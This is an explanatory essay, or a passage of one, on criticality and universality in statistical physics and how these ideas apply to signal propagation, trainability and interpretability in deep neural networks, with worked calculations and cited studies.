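# Criticality and universality in neural networks, and what they would mean for interpretability

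## Phase transitions, critical points and universality classes

A phase transition is a qualitative change in the collective behaviour of a system with very many parts, such as water boiling or iron losing its magnetization when heated. Near some of these transitions, chemically different materials follow the same numerical laws, which physicists call universality. Artificial neural networks also consist of very many simple interacting parts, and researchers use the physicists' vocabulary to describe how signals pass through a network's layers, how abilities can appear suddenly in training, and how separately trained networks come to resemble one another. In physics, these terms have exact definitions, and measurements can show that a system doesn't meet them.

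A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights to form weighted sums, and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear curve, the activation function. Theorists often choose the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A layer's width is the number of sums (or units) it contains, and the network's depth is the number of layers. At initialization, before the network has seen any data, engineers draw the weights at random from a distribution whose variance they choose. Training then changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Large networks have billions of weights, too many to follow one at a time. Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network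 computes internally, and physics is appealing here partly because physicists have long described huge collections of molecules with a few collective quantities.

### Order parameters and kinds of transition

Describing a phase transition requires at least two quantities, a control parameter and an order parameter. The control parameter is the quantity the experimenter varies, such as temperature or pressure in a fluid, or the variance of the initial weights or the share of data available for training in a neural network. The order parameter is a measured quantity that is near zero in one phase and clearly non-zero in the other. In *Theories of Matter*, Kadanoff (2010) gives magnetization as the order parameter for a magnet, and the density minus the density at the critical point as the order parameter for a fluid.

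Boiling is a first-order transition. The density jumps, and liquid and vapour can coexist while it happens. Raising the temperature and pressure together along the boiling line narrows the gap between the two densities. Thomas Andrews discovered in 1869, working with carbon dioxide, that the gap eventually closes. For carbon dioxide, this happens at 31.1 °C and 73 atmospheres. This is a critical point, and the transition there is continuous because the order parameter, the difference in density, reaches zero without a jump. Near the critical point, patches of denser and thinner fluid form, and their typical size, the correlation length, grows without bound as the fluid approaches that point. The patches scatter light, so the clear fluid turns milky.

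At a somewhat higher temperature, steadily compressing carbon dioxide takes it from a gas-like density to a liquid-like one without a phase transition. The change may be fairly steep, but it stays smooth however much carbon dioxide the vessel holds. Physicists call such a change a crossover. A steep crossover and a true transition can look alike on a single graph, which is the main difficulty in applying these terms to neural networks.

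### The mean-field magnet

The Ising model reduces a magnet to a grid of spins, each of which points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to align, and heat disturbs the alignment. Exact calculation is hard because every spin depends on its neighbours, which depend on theirs. Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss found a way round this, which Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, works through for the Ising case. A single spin in a magnetic field of strength *h*, in suitable units, has the average value tanh *h*. Now replace the fluctuating neighbours of a spin by their average, *m*, and treat their influence as an additional field. The average that goes into the calculation has to equal the average that comes out. With no external field, and with temperature in units of the critical temperature, this requirement reads

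*m* = tanh(*m*/*T*).

The value *m* = 0 always solves the equation. Other solutions exist only if the curve on the right starts out steeper than the line on the left, and its initial slope is 1/*T*, so they exist only below *T* = 1. There the magnet has two stable states, +*m* and −*m*, with lower free energy than the unmagnetized one. (Free energy is the quantity that a system in thermal equilibrium minimizes.)

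Solving the equation numerically gives *m* ≈ 0.53 at *T* = 0.9, 0.17 at *T* = 0.99 and 0.055 at *T* = 0.999. The distance to the critical temperature shrinks tenfold at each step, while *m* falls by a factor of 3.05 and then 3.15, approaching √10 ≈ 3.16. For small *x*, tanh *x* is close to *x* − *x*³/3, and substituting this into the equation gives *m* ≈ √(3(1 − *T*)). The magnetization therefore vanishes as the distance from the critical point raised to the power 1/2. This power is called a critical exponent, and the exponent for the order parameter is written β.

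The same small model also has a first-order transition. At a temperature of 0.9, the equilibrium magnetization jumps from −0.53 to +0.53 as an external field changes from negative to positive. Above the critical temperature, the model's magnetic susceptibility, which measures how strongly the magnetization responds to a very weak field, equals *T*/(*T* − 1). It is 11 at *T* = 1.1 and 101 at *T* = 1.01, and it grows without limit as *T* approaches 1.

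One way to solve the equation is to guess a value for *m*, compute tanh(*m*/*T*), and put the result back in until it stops changing. A deep network with one tanh unit per layer, and the weight 1/*T* in every layer, does one round of this calculation per layer. Every input fades towards zero if the weight is below 1, but above 1 the signal settles at a non-zero value with the same sign as the input. Wide networks with random weights have a richer counterpart to this transition, called the order–chaos boundary.

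### Exponents that disagree with mean-field theory

Van der Waals' 1873 theory of fluids replaces molecular forces with averages in much the same way, and it too gives β = 1/2. But Andrews' data lay much closer to 1/3, and in 1945 E. A. Guggenheim fitted the boiling line of seven fluids with β = 1/3. The value 1/2 is also wrong for the two-dimensional Ising model. C. N. Yang built on Lars Onsager's exact solution of that model to calculate its magnetization, and obtained β = 1/8. The three-dimensional model has no known exact solution, but *Minimally subtracted six loop renormalization of O(n)-symmetric φ⁴ theory and critical exponents* (2017) gives an approximate value of β = 0.3260, with an uncertainty of 0.0005.

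| System | β | Fall in the order parameter for each tenfold approach to the critical point |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field magnet | 1/2 | 3.16 times |
| Two-dimensional Ising model | 1/8 | 1.33 times |
| Three-dimensional Ising model | 0.326 | 2.12 times |
| Fluids (Guggenheim's fit) | about 1/3 | 2.15 times |

Mean-field theory fails near a critical point because it averages out the fluctuations, which dominate there. According to a criterion due to A. P. Levanyuk and Vitaly Ginzburg, the theory gives the correct leading behaviour for Ising-like systems above four dimensions but not below. Kadanoff notes that it also works well when forces have such a long range that each particle interacts directly with many others. A unit in a wide layer is closer to this case than a spin with six neighbours, because it sums over all the units in the previous layer.

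The last two rows of the table are the surprising ones, since a fluid has no grid or spins. The agreement extends beyond β. The exponent ν, which governs the growth of the correlation length, is 0.63002 in computer simulations of the three-dimensional Ising class and 0.629971 by the conformal bootstrap, which uses symmetry and consistency conditions instead of simulation. *Conformal bootstrap* (2025) reports that such predictions also match laboratory measurements.

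*Long-range correlations in the statistical theory of critical fluid* (2019) cites measurements of β between 0.34 and 0.36 for a number of fluids as grounds for doubting that fluids belong to the Ising universality class. A gap of a few hundredths from the Ising value is hard to interpret, because a fitted exponent depends on how near to the critical point the measurements are taken. Even for the mean-field magnet, a fit to the values at *T* = 0.9 and *T* = 0.99 alone would give 0.48 instead of 0.5. Superfluid helium, which belongs to a different class, shows a clearer discrepancy. An experiment in microgravity measured its heat-capacity exponent as −0.0127, while theory predicts −0.0151, each with a stated uncertainty of 0.0003. Physicists have not yet explained the difference, which shows how precisely a claim of shared critical behaviour can be tested.

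### How renormalization accounts for the agreement

The explanation came from studying how a system looks at increasingly coarse resolution. Leo Kadanoff introduced this idea in the 1960s, and Kenneth Wilson developed it into a full theory around 1970.

On a nine-by-nine grid of Ising spins, coarse-graining can replace each three-by-three block with a single spin that points the way most of the block's spins point. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) likens this to a majority vote. The new grid has three times the spacing of the old one, so rescaling shrinks all lengths by a factor of three to restore the original spacing. The next step is to find the couplings between the new spins that would reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the old ones. These usually differ from the original couplings, and some will be of a new kind, for instance between spins that are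 not neighbours. Wilson allowed every possible kind of coupling from the beginning and repeated the procedure indefinitely.

Repeating the procedure moves the couplings along a path through the space of possible models. In the two-dimensional Ising model, a coupling weaker than the critical value gets weaker each round until the spins are effectively independent, while a stronger one gets stronger until all the spins are aligned. If the magnet starts exactly at its critical point, the couplings instead approach a fixed point, a set of values that the procedure leaves unchanged. Because each round divides the correlation length by three, the correlation length at a fixed point must be either zero or infinite, and at this one it is infinite.

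Near the fixed point, the couplings can be combined so that each round multiplies each combination by a constant factor, ℓ^*y*, where ℓ is the block length (three, in the example) and *y* depends on the combination. A combination is a relevant parameter if *y* is positive, which makes it grow, and an irrelevant one if *y* is negative, which makes it shrink. The rare marginal case, *y* = 0, needs separate treatment.

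The measured and calculated exponents show how fast the sorting happens. In the three-dimensional Ising class, the distance from the critical temperature has *y* = 1/ν, about 1.59, and the slowest-fading irrelevant parameter has *y* of about −0.83. Blocking by three therefore multiplies the temperature distance by 5.7 and the irrelevant parameter by 0.4. After five rounds, if the system is still near the fixed point, the first is about six thousand times its starting value and the second is a hundredth of its own. Apart from shifting the critical temperature, the exact shape of the grid or a weak force between second neighbours affects only irrelevant parameters like this one.

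The Ising magnet has two relevant parameters, the distance from the critical temperature and the external field. Bringing a fluid to its critical point also requires adjusting two quantities, temperature and pressure. *3D Ising Model* (Rychkov, 2020) uses this correspondence to argue that the fixed point has exactly two relevant parameters. Both systems are three-dimensional, both have an order parameter that is a single number, and both approach the same fixed point under renormalization. All systems that approach the same fixed point form a universality class. They share critical exponents and scaling functions, which are curves that relate one near-critical quantity to another. Benjamin Widom proposed such a curve in 1965. If the magnetization and the distance from the critical temperature are each divided by a suitable power of the field, one function relates them for any small field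 and temperature distance.

Knowing a system's universality class leaves much about the system undetermined. Carbon dioxide and water share the exponent β, but carbon dioxide has its critical point at 31 °C and water at about 374 °C, and the exponents don't determine these temperatures. The overall scale of the magnetization also depends on the material. Rychkov points out that adding interactions between second neighbours changes the constant that relates lattice spins to the universal theory, but not the class. Such constants are called metric factors, and they have to be measured or calculated separately to make predictions for a particular fluid. Kadanoff warns that the reverse inference, from large-scale data to small-scale interactions, is close to impossible, because many microscopic systems lead to the same fixed point and coarse-graining discards information.

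### Finite systems and finite-size scaling

The jumps and unbounded responses described so far occur, strictly, only in infinite systems. In equilibrium, each arrangement of the spins has a positive weight that depends smoothly on temperature and field, and the free energy follows from the logarithm of the sum of these weights. A grid of 81 spins has 2⁸¹ arrangements, so the sum is finite. A finite sum of smooth positive terms is itself smooth and positive, so its logarithm is smooth too, and only an infinite sum can produce a sudden change. Mean-field theory violates this rule because its equation predicts a transition even for two spins joined by one bond, which Kadanoff considers a grave failure. Physicists were slow to recognize that sharp transitions require infinite systems. George Uhlenbeck recalled that a 1937 meeting in Amsterdam could not agree on whether statistical mechanics could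 explain a sharp transition at all, and that the chairman put the matter to a vote.

A cubic centimetre of air contains perhaps 10²⁰ particles, and the rounding of a transition in a sample of that size is far too slight to see. A network layer may have only a few thousand units, so a steep curve from one network of one size is weak evidence of a transition, because a rounded transition and a crossover could both produce it. Finite-size scaling distinguishes the two by systematically studying how the curve changes as the system grows. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a chain of tests, each with its own way of failing, for use on grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Before any test, the investigator has to decide what counts as the size of the system and what to measure as the order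 parameter, and neither choice is as obvious in a network as it is in a magnet.

The first test of a transition is whether the curve of the order parameter against the control parameter gets steeper as the system grows. If the curve is equally wide in small and large systems, the claim of a transition fails. Steepening alone is weak evidence, though, because the curves for different sizes may be steepest at different values of the control parameter.

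The second test looks for that location with the Binder cumulant,

*U* = 1 − ⟨*m*⁴⟩ / (3⟨*m*²⟩²),

where the angle brackets denote averages over many measurements of the order parameter *m*. In a hot magnet, *m* scatters around zero in a bell curve, for which ⟨*m*⁴⟩ equals 3⟨*m*²⟩², so *U* is 0. In a cold one, *m* is always close to one of two opposite values, ⟨*m*⁴⟩ equals ⟨*m*²⟩², and *U* is 2/3. The larger the magnet, the more closely *U* approaches these two limits on either side of the transition. In between, *U* depends essentially on the ratio of the system's size to the correlation length. At a critical point the correlation length of the infinite system is infinite, the ratio is zero for every size, and so all the curves pass through one value of *U* at one value of the control parameter. Small systems deviate a little, but if the crossings keep drifting as the size grows, or never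 occur, the test has failed. An order parameter that can only be positive lacks the limits of 0 and 2/3. Bi and colleagues argue that the crossing remains a valid diagnostic even then.

Fluctuations can also distinguish a continuous transition from a crossover. The susceptibility of a finite magnet peaks near the critical temperature, and in a continuous transition the height of the peak grows as a power of the system's size. For the three-dimensional Ising model the exponent is about 1.96, so doubling the edge of the sample makes the peak 3.9 times as high. At a crossover the peak levels off at a finite height as the system grows. The test needs a wide range of sizes, because a peak that levels off slowly can look like one that keeps growing if the largest system is still small. The result also depends on which alternative the power law is compared with. Bi and colleagues compare it with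 one simple saturating curve and state that this does not rule out every form of crossover.

Whether the transition is first-order or continuous becomes a question only once a system has passed all these tests. The distribution of the order parameter over repeated measurements helps distinguish the two. At a first-order transition, two phases coexist, so the distribution has two peaks, which stay apart while the valley between them deepens as the system grows. At a continuous transition, any gap between peaks shrinks towards zero with size. Growing fluctuations can't distinguish the two, because fluctuations grow with system size in both cases. A Binder cumulant minimum that falls below zero in large systems also points to a first-order transition, but it is weaker evidence if the distribution lacks two peaks.

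### Two meanings of universality

In interpretability, the universality hypothesis is the claim that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curved edge in an image. A circuit is a set of connected components that computes something from features. Researchers test the hypothesis by comparing the insides of trained networks, and the comparison doesn't involve critical exponents.

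In physics, universality means that most details of a system do not affect its behaviour near a critical point, whereas interpretability researchers use the word to mean that certain details recur across networks. Neither kind of universality implies the other. Carbon dioxide and a magnet have the same critical exponents, but nobody could infer from those exponents that one consists of mobile molecules and the other of atoms fixed in a crystal. Similarly, two networks could have identical exponents for how signals fade with depth while one classifies birds and the other translates French. Exponents measured at initialization describe the networks before they have learned anything. Conversely, two image classifiers might contain the same curve detector, unit for unit, without being near any phase transition, in which case they would have no critical exponents to share.

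Physicists have also used the term loosely. Kadanoff, who picked up the word "universality" in conversations with Sasha Polyakov and Sasha Migdal and introduced its technical sense into English, remarks that people now assign two systems to one universality class whenever they find that the two unexpectedly behave the same way. Some researchers hope to connect the physical idea itself with interpretability. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using renormalization to guide the design of tools that describe a network at several levels of detail. It does not claim that networks are strictly renormalizable, and it lists how far universality classes constrain or describe a model's behaviour as one of the questions that such a programme would have to answer.

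## The boundary between order and chaos in untrained networks

In the one-unit-per-layer tanh network described above, a signal fades if the weight is below 1 and survives if it is above 1. In wide layers with random weights, we can also track the difference between two inputs. On one side of a boundary, any two inputs become more alike with each layer until the output no longer depends on which one went in, while on the other side even nearly identical inputs become unlike. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated where this boundary lies by replacing many fluctuating values with their average, as Curie and Weiss did for the magnet.

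### The size of a single signal

Each unit in a fully connected network computes a weighted sum of the outputs of all the units in the previous layer and adds its own constant, the bias. The total is the unit's pre-activation. The weights and biases start as random numbers with mean zero. In a layer of *N* units, the weights have variance *W*/*N* and the biases have variance *B*. Dividing by *N* stops the sums from growing with the width. Theorists usually call *W* itself the weight variance.

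A pre-activation adds up many independent random terms, so across a very wide layer the pre-activations follow a bell curve centred on zero. One number, their variance *q*, then describes the whole layer, and it determines the variance in the next layer:

*q*ₗ₊₁ = *W* · E[φ(√*q*ₗ *z*)²] + *B*.

Here φ is the activation function, *z* is a standard normal random variable, and E is the average over *z*. The mean-field approximation replaces the actual average over the layer's units with E, and it becomes exact as the width goes to infinity.

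The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the simplest example. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Half of the bell curve is negative, so the average of φ² is *q*/2, and with zero biases each layer multiplies the variance by *W*/2. If *W* is 1.8, the factor is 0.9 and about 0.5% of the variance remains after 50 layers. If *W* is 2.2, the factor is 1.1 and the variance grows about 117-fold over the same 50 layers. Only *W* = 2 preserves the variance, and engineers often start ReLU networks at this value, a choice called He initialization.

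This example shows why the weight variance needs tuning, but it has no chaotic phase. Multiplying every weight in a zero-bias ReLU network by a constant rescales all of its signals without changing the angles between them, so *W* doesn't affect whether two inputs become more alike.

With tanh, the variance can't grow indefinitely. For any non-zero bias variance, it settles at a single value *Q*, however large or small the input was. In Poole and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 units per layer, this took about four layers. Beyond that depth, the size of a signal carries almost no information about the input.

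### The relation between two inputs

Let *c* be the correlation between the pre-activations that two inputs produce in the same layer. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Once both signals have the variance *Q*, the correlation follows a recursion of its own:

*c*ₗ₊₁ = (*W* · E[φ(*u*₁) φ(*u*₂)] + *B*) / *Q*,

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ come from bell curves with variance *Q* and correlation *c*ₗ. Identical inputs stay identical, so *c* = 1 always reproduces itself. Whether nearly identical inputs approach each other or separate depends on the slope of the recursion at that point,

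χ = *W* · E[φ′(√*Q* *z*)²],

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. A small difference between two signals shrinks or grows in each unit according to the local slope, and the next set of weights then scales it again. Each layer therefore multiplies a small value of 1 − *c* by χ. If χ is below 1, all inputs end up perfectly correlated, and the network is in the ordered phase. If χ is above 1, the correlation settles at some lower value, *C*, and the network is in the chaotic phase. The order–chaos boundary is the line χ = 1. *W* and *B* are the control parameters, and 1 − *C* is an order parameter that rises continuously from zero as the network crosses into chaos.

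With zero biases, the tanh boundary lies at *W* = 1, the same critical value as in the one-unit network. Biases move the boundary to larger weights for two reasons. Both inputs receive the same biases, which makes them more alike, and biases also make the signals larger, so they reach the flat parts of the tanh curve. For biases with a standard deviation of 0.3, *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2025) puts the boundary at a weight standard deviation of about 1.396, or *W* ≈ 1.95. Solving the equations at that point gives *Q* ≈ 0.76 and an average squared slope of 0.51, the reciprocal of 1.95.

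Poole and colleagues also sent a circle of inputs through random networks. In the ordered phase, the circle's image contracted. In the chaotic phase, it became more tangled with each layer, and its curvature grew exponentially with depth. They took this as a sign of how complicated a function a deep network can compute, which suggests that a little chaos may be useful.

### Correlation depth and gradients

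In the ordered phase, 1 − *c* shrinks as χ multiplied by itself once per layer, which equals e^(−*l*/ξ) after *l* layers if

ξ = −1 / ln χ.

This ξ is the correlation depth, the number of layers over which information about how two inputs differed falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. In the chaotic phase, the correlation approaches *C* instead of 1, so the slope is taken at *C*. As the network approaches the boundary from either phase, the slope tends to 1, so its logarithm tends to zero and ξ grows without limit. This depth corresponds to the correlation length of a fluid, with layers in place of distance.

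Training also requires information to travel backwards. The gradient lists how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight. A network computes it from the last layer to the first, multiplying by the same weights and slopes as on the way forward. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed that each layer multiplies the average squared gradient by χ. They had to assume that the weights on the way back are independent of those on the way forward, which is false but works well in wide networks.

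| χ | Correlation depth, in layers | Squared gradient remaining after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 90% |

An ordered network thus has vanishing gradients, and its early layers hardly learn. A chaotic one has exploding gradients, which make training steps erratic. At χ = 1.1, for example, the squared gradient grows about 14,000-fold over 100 layers. Researchers had known of vanishing gradients since the early 1990s, and the theory shows which settings produce them. Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients in random networks of 240 layers with 300 units each, using images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The gradients shrank or grew exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates, except near the boundary, where the networks' limited width affected the results.

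### The first training experiments

The same team then tested whether the correlation depth limits how deep a trainable network can be. They trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers, with weight variances from 1 to 4 and a bias variance of 0.05, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Networks could fit the training data if their depth was no more than about six times the correlation depth. At that depth, differences between inputs have shrunk to e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, of their original size. Schoenholz and colleagues had no explanation for the number six, but it held for both datasets, two training algorithms and runs of 200 to 14,000 steps. A limit that doesn't depend on the data is convenient for engineers but less promising for interpretability, because the distance to the boundary then contains no information about what the network will learn.

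A further experiment used dropout to separate the two possible causes of failure, lost correlations and badly scaled gradients. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Two copies of one input then produce different signals if different units are switched off for each, so a correlation of *c* = 1 no longer persists from layer to layer. The sharp transition disappears, much as a magnet's does in an external field. The correlation depth then stays finite at every setting, although the size of the gradients can still be stable. In the experiment, switching off just 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and this limit followed the correlation depth, which showed that stable gradients alone were not enough to make deeper networks trainable.

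These experiments used plain fully connected networks, whereas people now build deep networks with components that make them much less sensitive to the initial variances.

### Networks of finite width

A real layer averages over *N* units instead of infinitely many, so the multiplying factors vary at random from layer to layer and from network to network. Each layer contributes an independent error with variance proportional to 1/*N*, so the total variance over *L* layers is proportional to *L*/*N*, the depth-to-width ratio. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin build a systematic theory on this ratio in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*. The ratio controls how far a network's outputs depart from the bell curve of the infinite-width limit, and in their account these departures are also what allow a network to learn new internal representations. So a network should be neither too wide nor too narrow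 for its depth, and they estimate the best ratio.

In the 50-layer ReLU network at *W* = 2, the logarithm of the signal variance changes by a random step in each layer, with a mean of about −2.5/*N* and a variance of 5/*N*. With 100 units per layer, the total change across all layers has a standard deviation of 1.6, so two networks with identical settings can easily differ fivefold in signal variance. A typical network retains about 29% of the original variance, but the average over many networks stays exactly constant because growing signals in a few networks offset the losses in the rest. With 5,000 units per layer, a typical network retains 98%, and the standard deviation falls to 0.22.

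Some calculations found that finite width does not move the boundary to first order in 1/*N*, while simulations found that it does. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026), a single-author preprint, traces the disagreement to the gap between the typical and the average network. The calculations concern averages over networks, whereas a simulation follows individual ones. In a typical tanh network with a bias variance of 0.05, small differences between inputs keep their size at a weight variance about 8/*N* larger than the infinite-width value. For 64 units, the formula gives a shift of 0.12, and the simulations gave 0.14. This small shift had a large effect on gradients in networks of this width. Over 96 layers, the median squared gradient fell to 8% of its initial value on the infinite-width boundary and to 83% on the shifted one.

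### Residual connections, normalization and transformers

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the signal survives even if the layer contributes nothing. The variance can still grow too much, though. If every layer adds 10% to the variance, 50 layers multiply it by 117, as in the ReLU example, while adding 2% per layer multiplies it by only 2.7. The weight variance no longer has to be set to one exact value, and according to Roberts and colleagues, residual connections can extend the useful range to arbitrary depth. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) cites a result that a plain network on the order–chaos boundary shares some properties with a residual network.

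Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. The division alone would keep the signal's size constant in the ReLU networks with *W* = 1.8 and *W* = 2.2, but it can't stop two inputs from becoming alike, because dividing a signal by its own size doesn't change its direction. Subtracting the mean helps because it removes the positive part that any two ReLU outputs have in common, since they are never negative. In *Order and Chaos*, Jacot, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) found that very wide, deep ReLU networks end up in the ordered regime, and that layer normalization pushes them toward chaos. They also report that too much order slows training and too much chaos harms generalization.

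For the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the natural order parameter is the angle between tokens within a single input, instead of the correlation between two inputs. Tokens are words or pieces of words, each represented by a list of numbers. Attention layers mix information between tokens, and small fully connected networks then process each token separately. The angle is useful because mixing tends to make the tokens of one text alike. This effect is called rank collapse, and *Signal Propagation in Transformers* shows that it hinders training.

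In *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024) treat the tokens as interacting particles, which attract one another and collapse onto a line in the ordered phase, and repel one another and spread out evenly in the chaotic phase. The strength of the residual connections and the weight variances determine the phase. One exponent measures how fast the angles between tokens depart from their values at the boundary, and another measures how fast gradients grow or shrink. In a fully connected network χ determines both rates, but in a transformer they can differ, so a good initialization has to bring both exponents to zero. Cowsik and colleagues trained transformers from different initializations and found that the two exponents, calculated before training, predicted the final test loss well. This is stronger evidence than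 that of the 2016 experiments, which recorded whether networks could fit their training data.

A transformer can also fail at initialization in a way that has no counterpart in the theory of fully connected networks. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* describes entropy collapse, in which each token attends to very few others and training becomes unstable. *Transformers Get Stable* presents a scheme that keeps the sizes of signals and gradients constant throughout the model, which made it possible to train transformers with 1,000 layers.

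### The curse of depth

A network on the boundary can be trained and still generalize badly. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) studied how far signals saturate the tanh curve at different points along the boundary. It concludes that starting on the boundary is necessary but not sufficient for the best trainability. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2026) report that networks train poorly along most of the boundary, except where the bias variance is very small. They tested tanh networks with 300 layers of 300 units on MNIST.

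One reason is that the boundary only slows the loss of information. At χ = 1, each layer leaves a small difference unchanged to first order, and the next term in the expansion takes over. Writing ε for 1 − *c*, the recursion becomes

εₗ₊₁ = εₗ − κεₗ²,

and its solution is close to ε₀/(1 + κε₀*l*). The constant κ is larger where the activation function is more strongly curved. Tamai and colleagues calculate κ ≈ 0.233 for the tanh boundary point with a bias deviation of 0.3. Suppose that one pair of inputs starts with ε = 0.1 and another with ε = 0.01. After 100 layers the values are 0.030 and 0.0081. After 1,000 layers they are 0.0041 and 0.0030, so a tenfold difference in similarity has shrunk to a factor of 1.4. The decay follows a power law instead of an exponential, but it never stops.

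*The Curse of Depth in Kernel Regime* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau) analyzes how depth affects learning on this boundary in the limit of infinite width, where a single function of two inputs, the neural tangent kernel, governs training. Its value for inputs *x* and *x*′ measures how much a training step on *x* changes the output for *x*′. A useful kernel is large for similar inputs and small for dissimilar ones. On the boundary, as depth goes to infinity, the kernel's value for any two different inputs approaches one third of its value for an input paired with itself, so in the limit a training step on *x* changes the output equally for every other input, however similar it is to *x*.

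If such a network's outputs start at zero and it is trained to fit *n* examples exactly, the kernel equations give the same output for every new input, the sum of the training labels divided by *n* + 2. If half of the labels are +1 and half are −1, that output is zero. The network has memorized its training set and does no better than guessing on anything else. This is the curse of depth, and it applies at the boundary as well as in both phases. Hayou and colleagues had argued earlier, in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), that the kernel description can't account for the performance of deep, wide networks.

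Tamai and colleagues reply that the problem comes from letting the depth go to infinity with κ fixed. The kernel depends on the two through their product, κ*L*. If κ*L* is very small, the kernel hardly distinguishes between any inputs and training is slow, as in the ordered phase. If it is very large, the kernel takes the one-third form and the network fails to generalize, as in the chaotic phase. A network of finite depth can avoid both problems by starting at a suitable point on the boundary, with a smaller κ for a deeper network. The range they derive for κ*L* is loose and depends on how similar the inputs in the dataset are.

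In simulations, Caesar sent pairs of inputs with different degrees of similarity through random tanh networks and measured how well the similarity at the output indicated the similarity at the input. This measure stayed constant along the boundary until κ*L* reached about 2, and then fell. Keeping κ*L* at about 2 requires *Q* = 0.31 at 32 layers and 0.14 at 96. Extending this rule to 300 layers gives a bias variance below 0.001, which agrees with Ghavasieh and colleagues' finding that only the part of the boundary with very small biases trains well at that depth. They attribute this instead to how strongly the size of the signal responds to changes in the weights.

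The kernel argument is also limited because it takes the width to infinity before the depth. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, studied ReLU networks whose depth is comparable to their width. On the boundary and in the chaotic phase, the kernel's variation between random networks grows exponentially with depth. The kernel may stay constant during training only in the ordered phase. The one-third result therefore doesn't describe an individual network of comparable depth and width on the boundary, either at initialization or during training.

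Training runs offer some direct support for matching the boundary point to the depth. Caesar trained tanh networks with 64 units per layer on MNIST, without residual connections or normalization. One group started at *W* = 1 with zero biases, a point on the infinite-width boundary, and the other started at the point that the κ*L* rule selects. With 32 layers, the two groups reached similar test accuracies of 94.4% and 95.1%. With 96 layers, they reached 71% and 89%. The comparison doesn't isolate the choice of point, because the second group also had differently scaled weights in its first layer, and the first group's signals fade at this width. Adding the finite-width shift changed the 89% to 90%, which is within the statistical error.

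## Universality classes of signal propagation

Two signals that become identical in one layer of a network stay identical in every later layer. Physicists call this an absorbing state, meaning one that a system can enter but never leave, and they have sorted phase transitions to such states into universality classes. If untrained networks belong to one of these classes, the exponents of that class describe how differences between inputs fade near the order–chaos boundary, regardless of the network's details.

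### Absorbing states and directed percolation

An epidemic has an absorbing state because nobody can catch the disease once nobody is infected. An outbreak can persist indefinitely if each patient infects enough others, and otherwise it dies out. Directed percolation is the standard model of this kind of transition. In its simplest version, sites form a row, and each new row is the next moment in time. An active site activates each of its two neighbours in the next row with a fixed probability, which is the control parameter. The order parameter is the share of sites that are active in the long run. *Learning phase transitions by siamese neural network* (2024) lists forest fires and traffic among the model's other applications.

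*Universal scaling behavior of directed percolation and the pair contact process* states the hypothesis that a continuous transition into a single absorbing state generally belongs to the directed percolation class. The equation for this class has terms for growth, saturation, spreading to neighbouring sites, and noise. In *A simple unified view of branching process statistics*, di Santo, Villegas and colleagues (2016) single out the noise as the equation's most distinctive feature, because its size is proportional to the square root of the activity. Independent random events produce such noise. For example, if 100 sites pass on their activity at random, the total typically fluctuates by about 10. The noise disappears when the activity does, so it can't restart activity that has died out.

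In a neural network, depth takes the place of time, and the difference between two signals takes the place of the infection.

### Fully connected networks

Tamai and colleagues use 1 − *c*, written ε above, as the order parameter. In the limit of infinite width, each layer near the boundary changes it by

εₗ₊₁ − εₗ = γδεₗ − κεₗ²,

where δ is the distance of the weights' standard deviation from its critical value. In the chaotic phase, ε stops changing at γδ/κ, which is proportional to δ, so the exponent β is 1. Small departures from the steady state shrink by a fraction γ|δ| per layer, so the correlation depth is 1/(γ|δ|) and its exponent is also 1. Mean-field theory gives the same two values for absorbing transitions in general. (The mean-field magnet has β = 1/2 because its equation has a cubic term in place of the square.)

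In deep layers, the solution of this equation approaches

κ*l*ε = *x* / (1 − e^(−*x*)), with *x* = γδ*l*.

When κ*l*ε is plotted against γδ*l*, all networks should therefore fall on one curve, whatever their activation function. Tamai and colleagues obtained this collapse for several smooth activation functions, except in the first few layers. But they calculated the values from the infinite-width recursion, so the collapse is a check of their expansion near the boundary, not a measurement on actual networks. Many smooth recursions lead to the same equation near the point where their steady state becomes unstable.

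ReLU does not fit this curve because the function has a kink, which makes ε fall as 1/(κ*l*)² at the critical point instead of 1/(κ*l*). After 100 layers, ε is about 0.004 in a ReLU network and 0.043 in a tanh network with a bias deviation of 0.3.

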